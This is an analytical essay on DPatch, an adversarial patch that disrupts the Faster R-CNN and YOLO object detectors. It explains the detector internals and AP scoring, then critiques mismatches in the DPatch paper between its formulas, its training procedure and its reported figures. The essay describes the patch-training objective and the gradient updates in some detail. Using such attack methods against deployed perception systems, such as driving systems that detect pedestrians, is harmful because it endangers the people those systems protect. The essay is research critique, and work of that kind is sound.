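# DPatch and adversarial patches against the region proposal stage of two-stage object detectors

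## Faster R-CNN, adversarial patches and how detectors are scored

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "car" or "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. An adversarial patch is a small visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make a model fail. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) described a square patch for object detectors, in some tests only 20 by 20 pixels, meant to make the detector focus on one corner of the image and miss or mislabel the real objects. It reported that the patch brought the accuracy of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, close to zero. Later researchers measured much weaker effects when they kept the patch's pixel values within the range allowed in a real image. Judging these results requires some knowledge of how Faster R-CNN finds objects and how researchers score it.

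### One image through Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. Its first stage proposes regions likely to hold an object of any kind, and its second stage assigns a class to each region and refines its box. Ren, He and colleagues introduced the design in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice where accuracy matters, such as in autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance. The settings below are the 2015 paper's defaults.

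Faster R-CNN first rescales a photograph, say of a street with one car and one pedestrian, so that its shorter side measures 600 pixels. The result might be 1000 by 600. A stack of convolutional layers (13 in the version built on VGG-16, a widely used image network) then turns the photograph into a feature map, a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. Each position holds a long list of numbers that describe the part of the image around it. Both stages of the detector use this map. Because they share it, generating proposals takes only about 10 of the 198 milliseconds that the whole system spends on each image. Sharing also means that anything that disturbs the map disturbs the input to both stages.

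The first stage, the region proposal network (RPN), slides a window of 3 by 3 positions over the map. At every position it considers nine reference boxes called anchors. These have areas of 128², 256² or 512² pixels, and each size comes in three shapes: a square, a box twice as wide as it is high, and a box twice as high as it is wide. For this image that makes 60 × 40 × 9 = 21,600 anchors, which the paper gives as "roughly 20000". With VGG-16, the window's receptive field, the area of the input image that can influence its output, is 228 pixels across. The RPN therefore scores its largest anchors using only part of the image inside them. Ren and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the middle of an object often gives a rough idea of its extent.

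For each anchor the RPN computes a score and a correction. The score is the objectness, the estimated probability that the box holds an object of any class. The correction consists of four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object better. If an anchor has its centre at $(x_a, y_a)$, width $w_a$ and height $h_a$, the corrected box has

$$x = x_a + t_x w_a, \quad y = y_a + t_y h_a, \quad w = w_a e^{t_w}, \quad h = h_a e^{t_h}.$$

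With an anchor 128 pixels wide, for example, $t_x = 0.25$ moves the centre 32 pixels to the right, and $t_w = 0.405$ widens the box to about 192 pixels.

By now the car has dozens of overlapping boxes on it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) thins them out. It keeps the box with the highest objectness, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, moves on to the highest-scoring box still left, and continues down the list. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The threshold here is 0.7, which is rather lenient: a box 100 pixels square and a copy of it shifted 20 pixels sideways have an IoU of 0.67, so both survive. About 2,000 boxes remain per image, and at test time the detector passes on only the 300 with the highest objectness. These are the proposals. (Liu and colleagues call them regions of interest, or RoIs.)

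The second stage, the detection head, comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). Proposals differ in size but the head needs inputs of equal size, so it divides each proposal's portion of the feature map into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps the largest value in each cell. From these values it computes a probability for each class and one for "background" (21 probabilities for a dataset with 20 classes), as well as a separate refinement of the box for each class. A last round of NMS runs class by class, so a "car" box can suppress another "car" box but never a "person" box. In the street scene, one box should remain on the car and one on the pedestrian, while the proposals on tarmac and sky are classified as background.

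The proposal stage is an interesting target because the head can adjust a proposal but cannot recover an object that none of the 300 proposals comes near.

### How the two stages learn

RPN training labels anchors as positive or negative based on their IoU with the boxes of real objects. An anchor is positive if its IoU with any real box is above 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of all anchors with some real box. The second rule ensures that an object still gets a positive anchor when no anchor fits it well. An anchor is negative if its IoU with every real box is below 0.3. Training ignores anchors that fall in between and those that extend past the edge of the image, which leaves about 6,000 per image.

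Nearly all of these are negative, and training on the lot would teach the network mostly to answer "no object". Ren and colleagues instead draw 256 anchors at random from each image, up to half of them positive, and fill up with negatives where positives run short. The loss over this sample is

$$L_{RPN} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{256}\sum_{i}\ell(p_i, y_i)}_{\text{object or background}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{2400}\sum_{i:\,y_i = 1} R(t_i - t_i^*)}_{\text{box}}.$$

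Here $p_i$ is the objectness of anchor $i$, and $y_i$ is its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The function $\ell$ is the log loss, which is about 0.1 for a positive anchor with an objectness of 0.9 and about 4.6 for one with an objectness of 0.01. The vector $t_i$ holds the four corrections from above, and $t_i^*$ holds the corrections that would make the anchor match the real box exactly. $R$ penalizes the difference between them, quadratically when it is small and linearly when it is large. Only positive anchors contribute to the second sum. The divisors are the number of sampled anchors, 256, and the approximate number of positions on the feature map, 2,400. With $\lambda = 10$, the two terms have nearly equal weight.

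Girshick's loss for the detection head has the same build. One part is the log loss on the correct class, background included, and the other penalizes errors in the final box wherever there is a real object to fit. The complete detector thus has four losses:

$$L_{total} = L_{object/background} + L_{RPN\ box} + L_{class} + L_{final\ box}.$$

Ren and colleagues trained the two stages in alternation for the experiments in their paper. They also released a version that trains both stages together on the combined losses, and found that it gave similar accuracy in 25 to 50 per cent less time. When this joint version computes gradients for the head, it treats the proposal coordinates as fixed, although they also depend on the image. This approximation affects attackers who optimize a patch by running gradients back through such code, because only the RPN's own two losses then provide a direct signal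 about where the proposals should go.

YOLO, the other detector in the DPatch experiments, is a one-stage detector, meaning it has no proposal stage. The original version, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. In a single pass, it predicts two boxes with confidences and one set of class probabilities for each cell, for a total of 98 boxes.

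### Patches against image classifiers

The adversarial patch began as an attack on classifiers, networks that assign one label to a whole image. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and the attacker had to compute a new change for each image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead replaced part of the image with a conspicuous sticker designed to work in any scene. In their demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. After they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

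They obtained the patch by maximizing an average over many random draws, where draw $n$ consists of an image $x_n$, a transformation $t_n$ and a location $l_n$:

$$J(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P\big(\hat y \;\big|\; A(p;\, x_n, t_n, l_n)\big).$$

The operator $A$ takes the patch $p$, rotates and scales it according to $t_n$, and pastes it into image $x_n$ at location $l_n$. $\hat y$ is the class that the attacker wants to see, here "toaster". Because the average takes in many images, positions and transformations, gradient ascent cannot settle on a pattern that works only beside bananas or only in one corner. (Liu and colleagues, where they restate this formula, gloss $\hat y$ as the true label. That cannot be right, since a patch that maximized the probability of the true label would help the classifier.)

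This is a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses in advance which wrong answer the model should give. An untargeted attack only tries to make the model fail, which is generally easier. Brown and colleagues note that a universal, targeted patch has to cover far more of the image than an untargeted change made for one known picture, where altering a single pixel is sometimes enough if the image is very small.

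Brown and colleagues also varied what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute how the output responds to every pixel of the patch, while a black-box attacker has neither. For the white-box tests, they trained a patch on one network, or on five jointly, and tested it on the same networks. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. The patch still worked, though it had to be larger. On a third-party phone app, it had some effect only if it filled a significant part of the picture.

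"Black-box" can describe more than one kind of attack. Brown and colleagues tested transfer, where a patch trained on networks the attacker owns is used against one the attacker does not. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending classifiers, cites a different kind, PatchAttack, which finds its patches by reinforcement learning and needs no access to a network's internals. When Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack, they mean transfer, and training the patch still requires full access to some detector.

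One technical step deserves attention because so much later depends on it. An image file stores each colour value in a fixed range, usually 0 to 255, which software commonly rescales to 0 to 1. Gradient steps take no notice of that range. If a pixel stands at 0.95 and the gradient calls for an increase of 0.2, the new value is 1.15, and after some thousands of steps it may be 30. Clipping forces the value back after each update:

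$$p \leftarrow \min(1, \max(0, p)).$$

Without this line, the attack produces a patch that no printer can print and no ordinary image file can store. The network still processes it, because its input is only an array of numbers. Convolution is linear, so pixels thirty times as bright as white produce a first-layer response about thirty times as strong. Such a patch may succeed simply because its values are so large, which is little evidence of what a physical sticker could do.

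Brown and colleagues thought their patch worked because classifiers learn to pick out the most salient item in an image, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Classifiers have to learn this because each training image has one label even when it shows several things. Brown and colleagues therefore predicted that a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster without changing its detections in the rest of the image. Liu and colleagues later pasted the toaster patch into an image and found that Faster R-CNN still recognized the other objects, so they designed DPatch.

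### Average precision, and two ways to lose it

Average precision (AP) is the standard score for one class, and it depends on both what a detector finds and how it ranks its detections. Most of the DPatch experiments use Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 annotated photographs with 20 object classes. Everingham and Winn (2007) set out its rules in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*. A detection counts as correct if it names the right class and its box has an IoU above 0.5 with a real object. Each object can be found only once, so five boxes on the same car give one correct detection and four false ones. For each class, the evaluation pools the detections from all test images into one list and sorts it by confidence.

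Suppose the test images contain four cars, and the detector returns five "car" boxes:

| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

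Precision is the share of the detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cars found so far. AP is the area under the curve that plots one against the other, after a small repair. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes it as filling in the dips: each precision gives way to the highest precision found at the same or any greater recall. The 2007 rules approximate the area by reading off this repaired curve at eleven levels of recall:

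$$AP = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} \; \max_{\tilde r \ge r} p(\tilde r).$$

In the example, the six levels from 0 to 0.5 each score 1.00. Levels 0.6 and 0.7 each score 0.75, and the last three score 0 because the detector never finds the fourth car. The sum is 7.5, so AP is 7.5/11, or 68 per cent.

If an attack hides two of the three cars the detector used to find, only the detection at rank 1 remains. Precision is perfect, but recall stops at 0.25. Interpolated precision is therefore 1 at recall levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and zero at the other eight, so AP falls to 3/11, or 27 per cent.

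The second kind of damage adds false detections without removing correct ones. Adding six false "car" boxes with confidences above 0.95 to the original table leaves the boxes and confidences of the three correct detections unchanged, but moves them to ranks 7, 8 and 10. The highest precision on the curve is then 3/10, eight recall levels score 0.30, and AP is 22 per cent, which is lower than when two cars vanished.

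The two cases look the same in a results table, but they would be very different failures in a car that brakes for pedestrians. Scoring each class separately helps to tell them apart. A false box labelled "bike" lowers only the AP for bikes. If a patch that targets "bike" also lowers the AP for boats and sheep, the detector must be missing those objects, misplacing their boxes, mislabelling them, or giving them confidences so low that ordinary false detections outrank them. A sheep relabelled as a bike counts as both a missed sheep and a false bike.

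AP also counts every detection in the ranked list, even those with very low confidence, whereas a system in use has to ignore everything below some threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) criticizes AP on this point, among others, and gives the example of a real-time detector that discards all boxes with a confidence under 0.8. A fall in AP alone does not show what a user of such a system would notice.

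The eleven-point version of AP is coarse at very low scores. If a class has 200 objects in the test images and the detector finds only one, but ranks it first, recall is 0.005 and precision is 1. Precision then counts as 1 at recall level 0 and as 0 at the other ten levels, so AP is 1/11, or 9.09 per cent, while the area under the curve is 0.5 per cent. A 9.09 in a table may therefore reflect a single correct detection.

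Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the AP values over all classes. Benchmarks calculate it differently. The 2012 edition of Pascal VOC uses the true area under the curve, while COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes, samples 101 levels of recall and averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Because of the stricter thresholds, one of the Faster R-CNN models that Ren and colleagues trained on COCO scores only 21.5 per cent on the COCO average, compared with 42.1 per cent at an IoU of 0.5. On VOC 2007, their VGG-16 model reaches 69.9 per cent when trained on that dataset alone.

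An experiment in the Faster R-CNN paper gives a rough idea of how much mAP depends on the objectness scores. With a smaller network and a detection head trained on proposals from an older method, mAP was 56.8 per cent using the 300 highest-scoring proposals. It fell only to 51.4 per cent when 300 proposals were drawn at random, presumably because so many corrected anchors lie around each object that a random draw includes some of them. The scores mattered more with 100 proposals, where mAP was 55.1 per cent with them and 44.6 per cent without. A patch that merely made objectness uninformative would thus lower mAP by about five points at the usual setting of 300 proposals. To bring mAP near zero through the proposal stage, a patch would have to make the detector rank the boxes on real objects below hundreds of others in image after image.

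## How DPatch is trained

To train a DPatch, Liu and colleagues took detectors already trained on Pascal VOC 2007, kept their weights fixed, and used the loss to change the pixels of a small square. Ordinary training instead keeps the images fixed and changes the network's weights to lower the loss.

### One iteration

The patch starts as a square of random pixels, 40 by 40 by default. In each iteration, the training code takes a photograph, pastes the current patch into it, and replaces the photograph's annotations with a single entry containing the patch's position, width and height, and a class label. For a patch in the top left corner that the detector should report as a person, the entry is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15], where 15 is the index of "person".

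In the street scene with one car and one pedestrian, the patch is now the only object. The car counts as background, and so does the pedestrian, even though the target class is "person". The code runs the detector and computes the detector's usual loss against the new entry. It then backpropagates the gradient to the image and uses only the part that falls on the patch. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in Pascal VOC, only 4,800 of the 562,500 colour values can change.

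Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, compared DPatch with an attack of their own and wrote its update as a plain gradient step. In the notation of the DPatch paper, it is

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha \, \nabla_P \, L\big(A(x, s, P);\, y_t, B_t\big).$$

$A(x, s, P)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch $P$ pasted at position $s$. $y_t$ and $B_t$ are the label and the box in the new entry, $L$ is the detector's loss, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Because of the minus sign, each step moves the detector's output slightly closer to the false annotation.

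Liu and colleagues trained the patch for about 200,000 iterations. At one photograph per iteration, each of the 9,963 photographs in Pascal VOC 2007 would be used at least 20 times. The same pixels have to lower the loss on all of them, so the finished patch should also work on photographs it was not trained on. Training never uses the original annotations, so an attacker could use any set of unlabelled photographs.

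The procedure for YOLO is the same, but the loss is structured differently. Liu and colleagues used a version of YOLO that divides the image into a 10 by 10 grid of cells. The goal of training is for the cells that contain the patch to detect an object with high confidence and for all other cells to detect nothing.

### The untargeted formula does not match the procedure

The DPatch paper states its targeted objective as

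$$\hat P_t = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x, s, P);\, y_t, B_t)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x,s}$ is the average over photographs and patch positions. This is what the procedure above carries out. For the untargeted attack, the paper gives

$$\hat P_u = \arg\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x, s, P);\, \hat y, \hat B)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ and $\hat B$ are the true classes and boxes. This patch should make the detector as wrong as possible about the real car and the real pedestrian, and it does not matter what the detector reports instead.

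The paper's description of training contains no such step. It uses the same procedure for both attacks, except that the label in the new entry is 0 when the attack is untargeted. The box is still the patch's, and the true annotations do not appear. Lee and Kolter also describe DPatch as needing a crafted target even when it is untargeted. The direction of the update must also differ from the formula, because maximizing the loss against the patch's own box would favour patches that raise the objectness of the car and the pedestrian, which the false annotation marks as background. Liu and colleagues therefore presumably minimized the loss in both cases.

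The two objectives push an object's score down with different strengths. Take one anchor on the car and let $p$ be its objectness, which the RPN computes by squeezing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. With the log loss, the slope of the loss with respect to that raw score has size $p$ if the label is "background", as in the procedure, and $1 - p$ if the label is "object", as in the formula. At the start, when $p$ is 0.99, the procedure pushes the score down with a strength of 0.99 and the formula with a strength of only 0.01. Once $p$ has dropped to 0.05, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.95. The procedure therefore eases off as $p$ falls, whereas the formula pushes hardest on objects that the detector already misses. Lee and Kolter's attack maximizes the loss on the true labels, so it is closer to Liu and colleagues' untargeted formula than DPatch seems to be.

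The meaning of label 0 has to be inferred. The paper's tables list the 20 classes in a fixed order, with "person" fifteenth, so its index of 15 implies that counting starts at 1 and that 0 belongs to no object class. Fast R-CNN reserves 0 for background. If Liu and colleagues followed that convention, the untargeted patch is meant to make the RPN propose only the patch and the head classify it as background, so that the detector returns an empty list. This fits their remark that the detector need not locate an untargeted patch accurately or assign it to a class.

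This reading is less certain for YOLO, which has no background class. In code that numbers its classes from 0, label 0 would mean "aeroplane", and the "untargeted" patch would be a targeted one. Liu and colleagues mention only a YOLO model in the instructions published with their code, so the instructions do not show what the label did in Faster R-CNN.

### What the false annotation does to the anchors

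The RPN's labelling rules were designed for real objects and work poorly for a small patch. The paper does not specify whether the code pastes the patch into the photograph before or after the detector resizes it, but the patch sizes make most sense if pasting comes first. In that case, when Faster R-CNN enlarges a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels to 800 by 600, it also enlarges the patch 1.6 times. The smallest anchors have an area of 128² pixels. If such an anchor contains the whole patch, their IoU is the area of the patch divided by the area of the anchor. For the default patch, which is 64 pixels wide after resizing, this is 64²/128², or 0.25.

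The overlap is worse in the top left corner, because training ignores anchors that extend past the edge of the image. Anchor centres usually lie 8, 24, 40 and so on pixels from the edge. With that spacing, the first square anchor that fits starts 8 pixels from the top and left edges of the image, so it misses a strip of the patch along both.

| Patch in the photograph | Patch after enlargement | IoU with a 128-pixel anchor, best alignment | Best IoU with the patch in the corner |
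|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 40 × 40 | 64 × 64 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 80 × 80 | 128 × 128 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Rounding the anchor sizes differently changes some of these values by a few hundredths. Pasting the patch after resizing, rather than before, lowers the best possible values to 0.02, 0.10 and 0.39.

Only the 80-pixel patch has an anchor whose IoU passes the 0.7 threshold for a positive anchor. The two smaller patches get a positive anchor only through the second rule, which makes the anchor with the highest IoU positive however low that IoU is. In the corner, each of the three sizes has only one positive anchor.

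For the smaller patches, that anchor's neighbours get the opposite label. The square anchor one step to the right of the best one covers nearly the same part of the image, but its IoU with the default patch is only about 0.12. This is below 0.3, so it counts as background. A real object that fits its anchors well does not cause this conflict, because the anchors around the best ones mostly have IoUs between 0.3 and 0.7, and training leaves them out. The same happens with the 80-pixel patch, where the corresponding neighbour has an IoU of 0.62.

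The smaller patches also require unusually large box corrections. To shrink a 128-pixel anchor to the 64 pixels of the default patch, the RPN has to output $t_w = \ln(64/128) = -0.69$, and for the 20-pixel patch, $-1.39$. An anchor that exceeds the 0.7 threshold never needs a width correction beyond about 0.36 in either direction, so the detector's training included few corrections this large. Liu and colleagues noted that the box loss for a patch targeting "bike" was still comparatively high after 200,000 iterations, and the large corrections may be one reason.

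Every anchor on the car and the pedestrian is labeled as background, because none of them overlaps the patch. In principle, this is the part of the training that suppresses real objects, but how much it contributes depends on the sampling.

About 5,800 anchors lie entirely inside an image of 800 by 600 pixels. The RPN loss uses 256 of them, made up of the one positive anchor on the patch and 255 negatives drawn at random, so each negative anchor has about a 4.4 per cent chance of being sampled. If the car fills a square of 256 by 256 pixels, about 17 anchors have an IoU above 0.7 with it, and on average 0.75 of them are sampled. In nearly half of all iterations none are sampled, and the anchors that fit the car best then contribute nothing to the RPN loss.

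With the true annotations, those 17 anchors would be positive, and every sample would include all of them, about 23 times as many as under the false annotation. The untargeted formula and the procedure therefore differ here too. Random sampling makes the pressure on real objects weak and noisy but does not remove it. If every photograph contained one object of this size, such anchors would be sampled about 150,000 times over 200,000 iterations, while the anchor on the patch would be sampled in every iteration. Lee and Kolter later blamed a related imbalance for DPatch's weakness against YOLOv3, a newer version of YOLO.

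This assumes that the patch can influence the anchors on the car. If the patch lies outside an anchor's receptive field, that anchor gives the patch zero gradient, no matter how often sampling picks the anchor.

Even where the gradient does reach the patch, a low RPN loss may not hide the car. Liu and colleagues wanted the patch to become "the only valid RoI", but at test time Faster R-CNN passes on its 300 highest-scoring boxes, however low their scores are. Suppose the patch has lowered the objectness of an anchor on the car from 0.99 to 0.05. The log loss for that anchor has fallen from 4.6 to 0.05, so further training can reduce it very little. If the anchors on tarmac and sky score 0.001, the car still outranks them. The patch cannot fill all 300 places because NMS deletes boxes that overlap too closely. The car's box therefore still reaches the detection head, which can still classify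 it as a car.

### Which proposals the detection head learns from

The head has its own sampling rule, which in some implementations excludes the real objects. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) describes the usual settings. A proposal counts as foreground if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.5. In Fast R-CNN, it counts as background if its highest IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the loss excludes proposals below 0.1. The target ratio is three background proposals per foreground proposal.

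In ordinary training, the lower limit of 0.1 restricts the head's background examples to near misses, such as a box around half a car. With the false annotation, the patch is the only labelled box, so a proposal on the car has an IoU of 0 with it. That proposal counts as neither foreground nor background and is left out of the head's loss, which then produces gradients only from boxes near the patch. These gradients can make the patch look like a person or a television, but they don't directly train it to stop the detector from recognizing cars, so any gradient that does has to come from the RPN's loss.

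Other implementations set the lower limit to 0, so proposals on the car count as background. There are probably many of these, because the RPN passes on its highest-scoring boxes and an undisturbed RPN scores cars highly. Suppose 100 of 2,000 proposals lie on the car and the head samples a common 128 proposals per image. Each iteration would then sample about six proposals on the car, compared with an average of 0.75 anchors in the RPN's sample. The head's loss would directly reward a patch that makes the head classify a car as background, and this might provide most of the training signal to suppress real objects.

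The description of DPatch's training does not give these limits, but the lower one affects how the attack works. If it was 0.1, DPatch could suppress distant objects only through the RPN or as a by-product of changes near the patch. If it was 0, the training also attacked the classifier, so a fall in accuracy would not show that the proposal stage had failed.

A 128-pixel anchor around the small default patch has an IoU of at most 0.25 with it, so the head treats the box as background unless the RPN makes it much smaller. At first there may be no foreground proposals, in which case the head's loss would not train the patch to resemble the target class. Widely used implementations avoid this by adding the labelled box to the proposals during training, so the head receives at least one box placed exactly on the patch in every iteration. The class loss can then fall even if the RPN still fails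 to locate the patch. At test time there is no labelled box to add, so the head may never receive that region.

### Position and pixel range

By default, the patch stays in the top left corner, and the box in the false annotation is the same in every iteration. The average over positions in the two formulas applies only to a variant in which Liu and colleagues draw a new position at random in each iteration. Moving the patch doesn't change its pixels, and the labelled box moves with it. Liu and colleagues apply no other transformations to the patch, whereas Brown and colleagues rotated and scaled their toaster sticker.

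With random placement, the patch has to be trained for only about 100 alignments with the feature map's grid, against changing backgrounds, although a 40-pixel patch has about 155,000 possible positions in a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels. One step on the feature map corresponds to 16 pixels of the enlarged image, or 10 pixels of the original. When a patch moves by a whole number of steps, a convolutional network's response to it shifts by the same number of steps and is otherwise unchanged, apart from the effects of the image's edges and the patch's surroundings. This leaves 10 different alignments in each direction.

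Moving the patch away from the corner also gives the RPN more positive anchors. Anchors of equal area that contain the whole patch all have the same IoU with it, so many of them tie for the highest value. For the default patch, roughly 10 to 40 anchors can tie, compared with only one in the corner; the number depends on how the code rounds the anchor sizes. These anchors take up more of the sample of 256, and the RPN can propose the patch from any of them. However, a patch in a random position sometimes covers part of a real object, and a missed detection there may be due to occlusion.

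The DPatch paper describes no clipping, and Lee and Kolter state that its patches are never clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Neither objective penalizes large values, so small updates can add up to pixel values far outside that range. A pixel value that changes by an average of 0.0001 per iteration in the same direction has changed by 20 after 200,000 iterations, which is 20 times the difference between black and white. Readers cannot tell from the pictures of patches in the DPatch paper whether this happened, because the pixel values have already been converted to colours that a screen or printer can reproduce.

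## What the DPatch authors reported

Liu and colleagues tested DPatch on Faster R-CNN and YOLO, both trained on Pascal VOC 2007. For Faster R-CNN they mostly used ResNet-101, a deeper image network than VGG-16, to compute the feature map. They pasted the same patch into every test photograph and calculated AP again for each of the 20 classes. Their two main tables contain these results, in per cent:

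| Detector tested | Patch | Printed mAP | Average of the 20 class values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | none | 75.10 | 75.33 |
| Faster R-CNN | untargeted | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Faster R-CNN | targeted at "tv" | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | trained on YOLO | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| YOLO | none | 65.70 | 65.67 |
| YOLO | untargeted | 0.00 | 3.40 |
| YOLO | targeted | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| YOLO | trained on Faster R-CNN | 0.02 | 0.02 |

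The last column is a check on the printed averages, and three of them fail it by more than a few hundredths.

The "tv" patch measures 20 by 20 pixels and sits in the top left corner, covering about 0.2 per cent of a 500 by 375 pixel photograph. It can hide very little of any object, so occlusion does not explain the fall. In four example photographs, Faster R-CNN's only detection was a "tv" on the patch, with a probability of 0.997 in one and 1.000 in the other three. In the YOLO examples, an untargeted patch caused the detector to classify a bike as a sofa and a person and shrink the predicted box to a dot. With a patch targeting "person", YOLO detected only a person and missed the horses in the picture.

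The tables have no row for an untrained patch, which would show how much damage any square of noise does. A graph of mAP during training partly fills this gap. The patch starts as random pixels, and mAP fell fastest in the first 40,000 iterations before levelling off at around 180,000. An untrained square must therefore have left the detector with a good deal of accuracy to lose. (The graph's horizontal axis, in thousands, ends at 20, so either the axis or the text is wrong by a factor of ten.)

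### Figures that disagree

According to the text, the untargeted patch reduces Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0, but the table gives 2.90, which matches the average of the class APs. For YOLO, the text and the table both give an untargeted mAP of 0, but seven of the 20 classes have an AP of 9.10. Rounding cannot explain the 0, because the average would be 0.21 even if those seven APs were zero. The mAP of 0.98 for the "tv" patch may come from a single wrong entry, since three classes in that row have an AP of 9.09 and the average would be 0.99 if one of them were zero.

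According to the abstract, DPatch lowers the mAP of both detectors to below 1 per cent. On Faster R-CNN, the patches targeting "cow" do this, with an mAP of 0.38 per cent or less, but the "tv" patch does not if its class values are right. Going by the class values for YOLO, the patch trained on Faster R-CNN brings mAP below 1 per cent, but neither of the patches trained on YOLO does.

These errors are small compared with a fall of about 70 points. A more important problem is that the paper leaves some doubt about which network Liu and colleagues attacked. In an earlier version, they reported a clean mAP for Faster R-CNN of 65.5 with VGG-16 and 70.0 with ResNet-101. In the version published in the CEUR Workshop Proceedings in 2019, these values are 70.01 and 75.10. Every clean class value for Faster R-CNN changed between the two versions, but all the values under attack are identical.

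Liu and colleagues may have replaced only the clean results with those of a better ResNet-101 model, but then the attacked rows would belong to the older, weaker model. Or they may have noticed that the clean results in the earlier table came from VGG-16, in which case the attacked rows may come from VGG-16 too. The second explanation has some support, since Ren and colleagues' own VGG-16 model scored 69.9 on this dataset. The text also leaves the attacked model unclear, because the untargeted patch reduces the VGG-16 model's mAP to 0 in the earlier version and the ResNet-101 model's in the later one. Neither version has a separate table of attacks on VGG-16, so the paper doesn't show whether the deeper network is easier or harder to attack.

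The claimed drop also grew between versions of the paper. The abstract of the first version reported a fall from 71 per cent to "25% and below", while later abstracts report "below 1%". In the final version, a patch targeting "bike" still leaves about 25 per cent, so the larger drop may be due more to trying other target classes than to any change in the training method.

### Why 9.09 keeps appearing

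Many of the remaining AP values are simple fractions of one eleventh. When the detector finds fewer than a tenth of the objects in a class, only the first of the eleven recall levels contributes to AP, so

$$AP = \frac{p_{max}}{11},$$

where $p_{max}$ is the highest precision anywhere in the ranked list. If the only correct detection is at rank $k$, then $p_{max} = 1/k$:

| Rank of the only correct detection | Highest precision | AP in per cent |
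|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.09 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1.52 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 1.30 |

When Liu and colleagues used the YOLO-trained patch against Faster R-CNN, nine of the 20 classes had one of these values: 4.55 for cars, 3.03 for cows and sofas, 2.27 for planes and boats, 1.52 for buses, trains and televisions, and 1.30 for motorbikes. The 9.10s in YOLO's untargeted row are presumably 9.09 rounded to one decimal place and printed with two.

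An AP of 9.09 results whenever the top detection is correct and recall stays below 0.1, so in a class with 4,000 objects the detector may have found anywhere from 1 to 399 of them. An AP above 9.09 requires a recall of at least 0.1. With the untargeted patch, Faster R-CNN scored 11.20 on chairs, 10.60 on cows and 9.80 on cars, so it still found at least a tenth of the objects in each of these classes.

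This makes differences between patches near the bottom of the scale almost meaningless. In the "tv" row, the three values of 9.09 (for dogs, people and sofas) make up about 95 per cent of the total over all classes, and just three correct detections in the whole test set could produce those values. The untargeted patch's 2.90 and the "tv" patch's 0.98 are therefore not evidence that the targeted attack is stronger, though the low scores do show that very few correct, well-ranked detections remained in most classes.

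### What happened to the real objects

With the "tv" patch, the average AP of the other 19 classes fell from about 75 to 1.5 per cent. False "tv" boxes on the patch lower only the AP for televisions, so the patch must also have disrupted detection of real objects in other classes, such as dogs and buses.

The "bike" patch is a clearer case because its results are far enough from zero for the class values to be informative. The average AP over the other 19 classes fell from about 75 to 27 per cent. With the patch, AP in those classes ranged from 8.68 for bottles to 41.09 for trains, and AP for bikes was 0.03.

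Liu and colleagues describe what happens to real objects in two ways. In one passage, they say Faster R-CNN ignores every region except the patch. In another, they say it still detects the objects but misclassifies them all as the target class. AP for the target class can help decide between these descriptions because, when the target class is "tv", a real television labeled "tv" still counts as correct if its box is accurate enough.

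Liu and colleagues measured an AP of 0.00 per cent for televisions under the "tv" patch and 0.03 per cent for bikes under the "bike" patch. Both values should have been higher if the patch had only changed labels. Suppose 5,000 test photographs contain 300 televisions, and the detector finds all of them but also reports one false "tv" per photograph with greater confidence. Precision then peaks at 300/5,300, which gives an AP of 5.7 per cent. Even with a hundred false "tv" boxes in every photograph, some on the patch and some on relabelled objects, AP would be about 0.06 per cent. Faster R-CNN must therefore have missed nearly all the real televisions, or at least put their boxes in the wrong place. The same reasoning applies to the bikes.

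With the smallest "cow" patch, AP for cows was 4.57, by far the highest value in its row, but this is compatible with Faster R-CNN finding nearly every cow or almost none. If the test photographs contain about 250 cows, a detector that found all of them but ranked them below one false cow per photograph would score 4.8. A detector with only one correct detection, at rank 2, would score 4.55.

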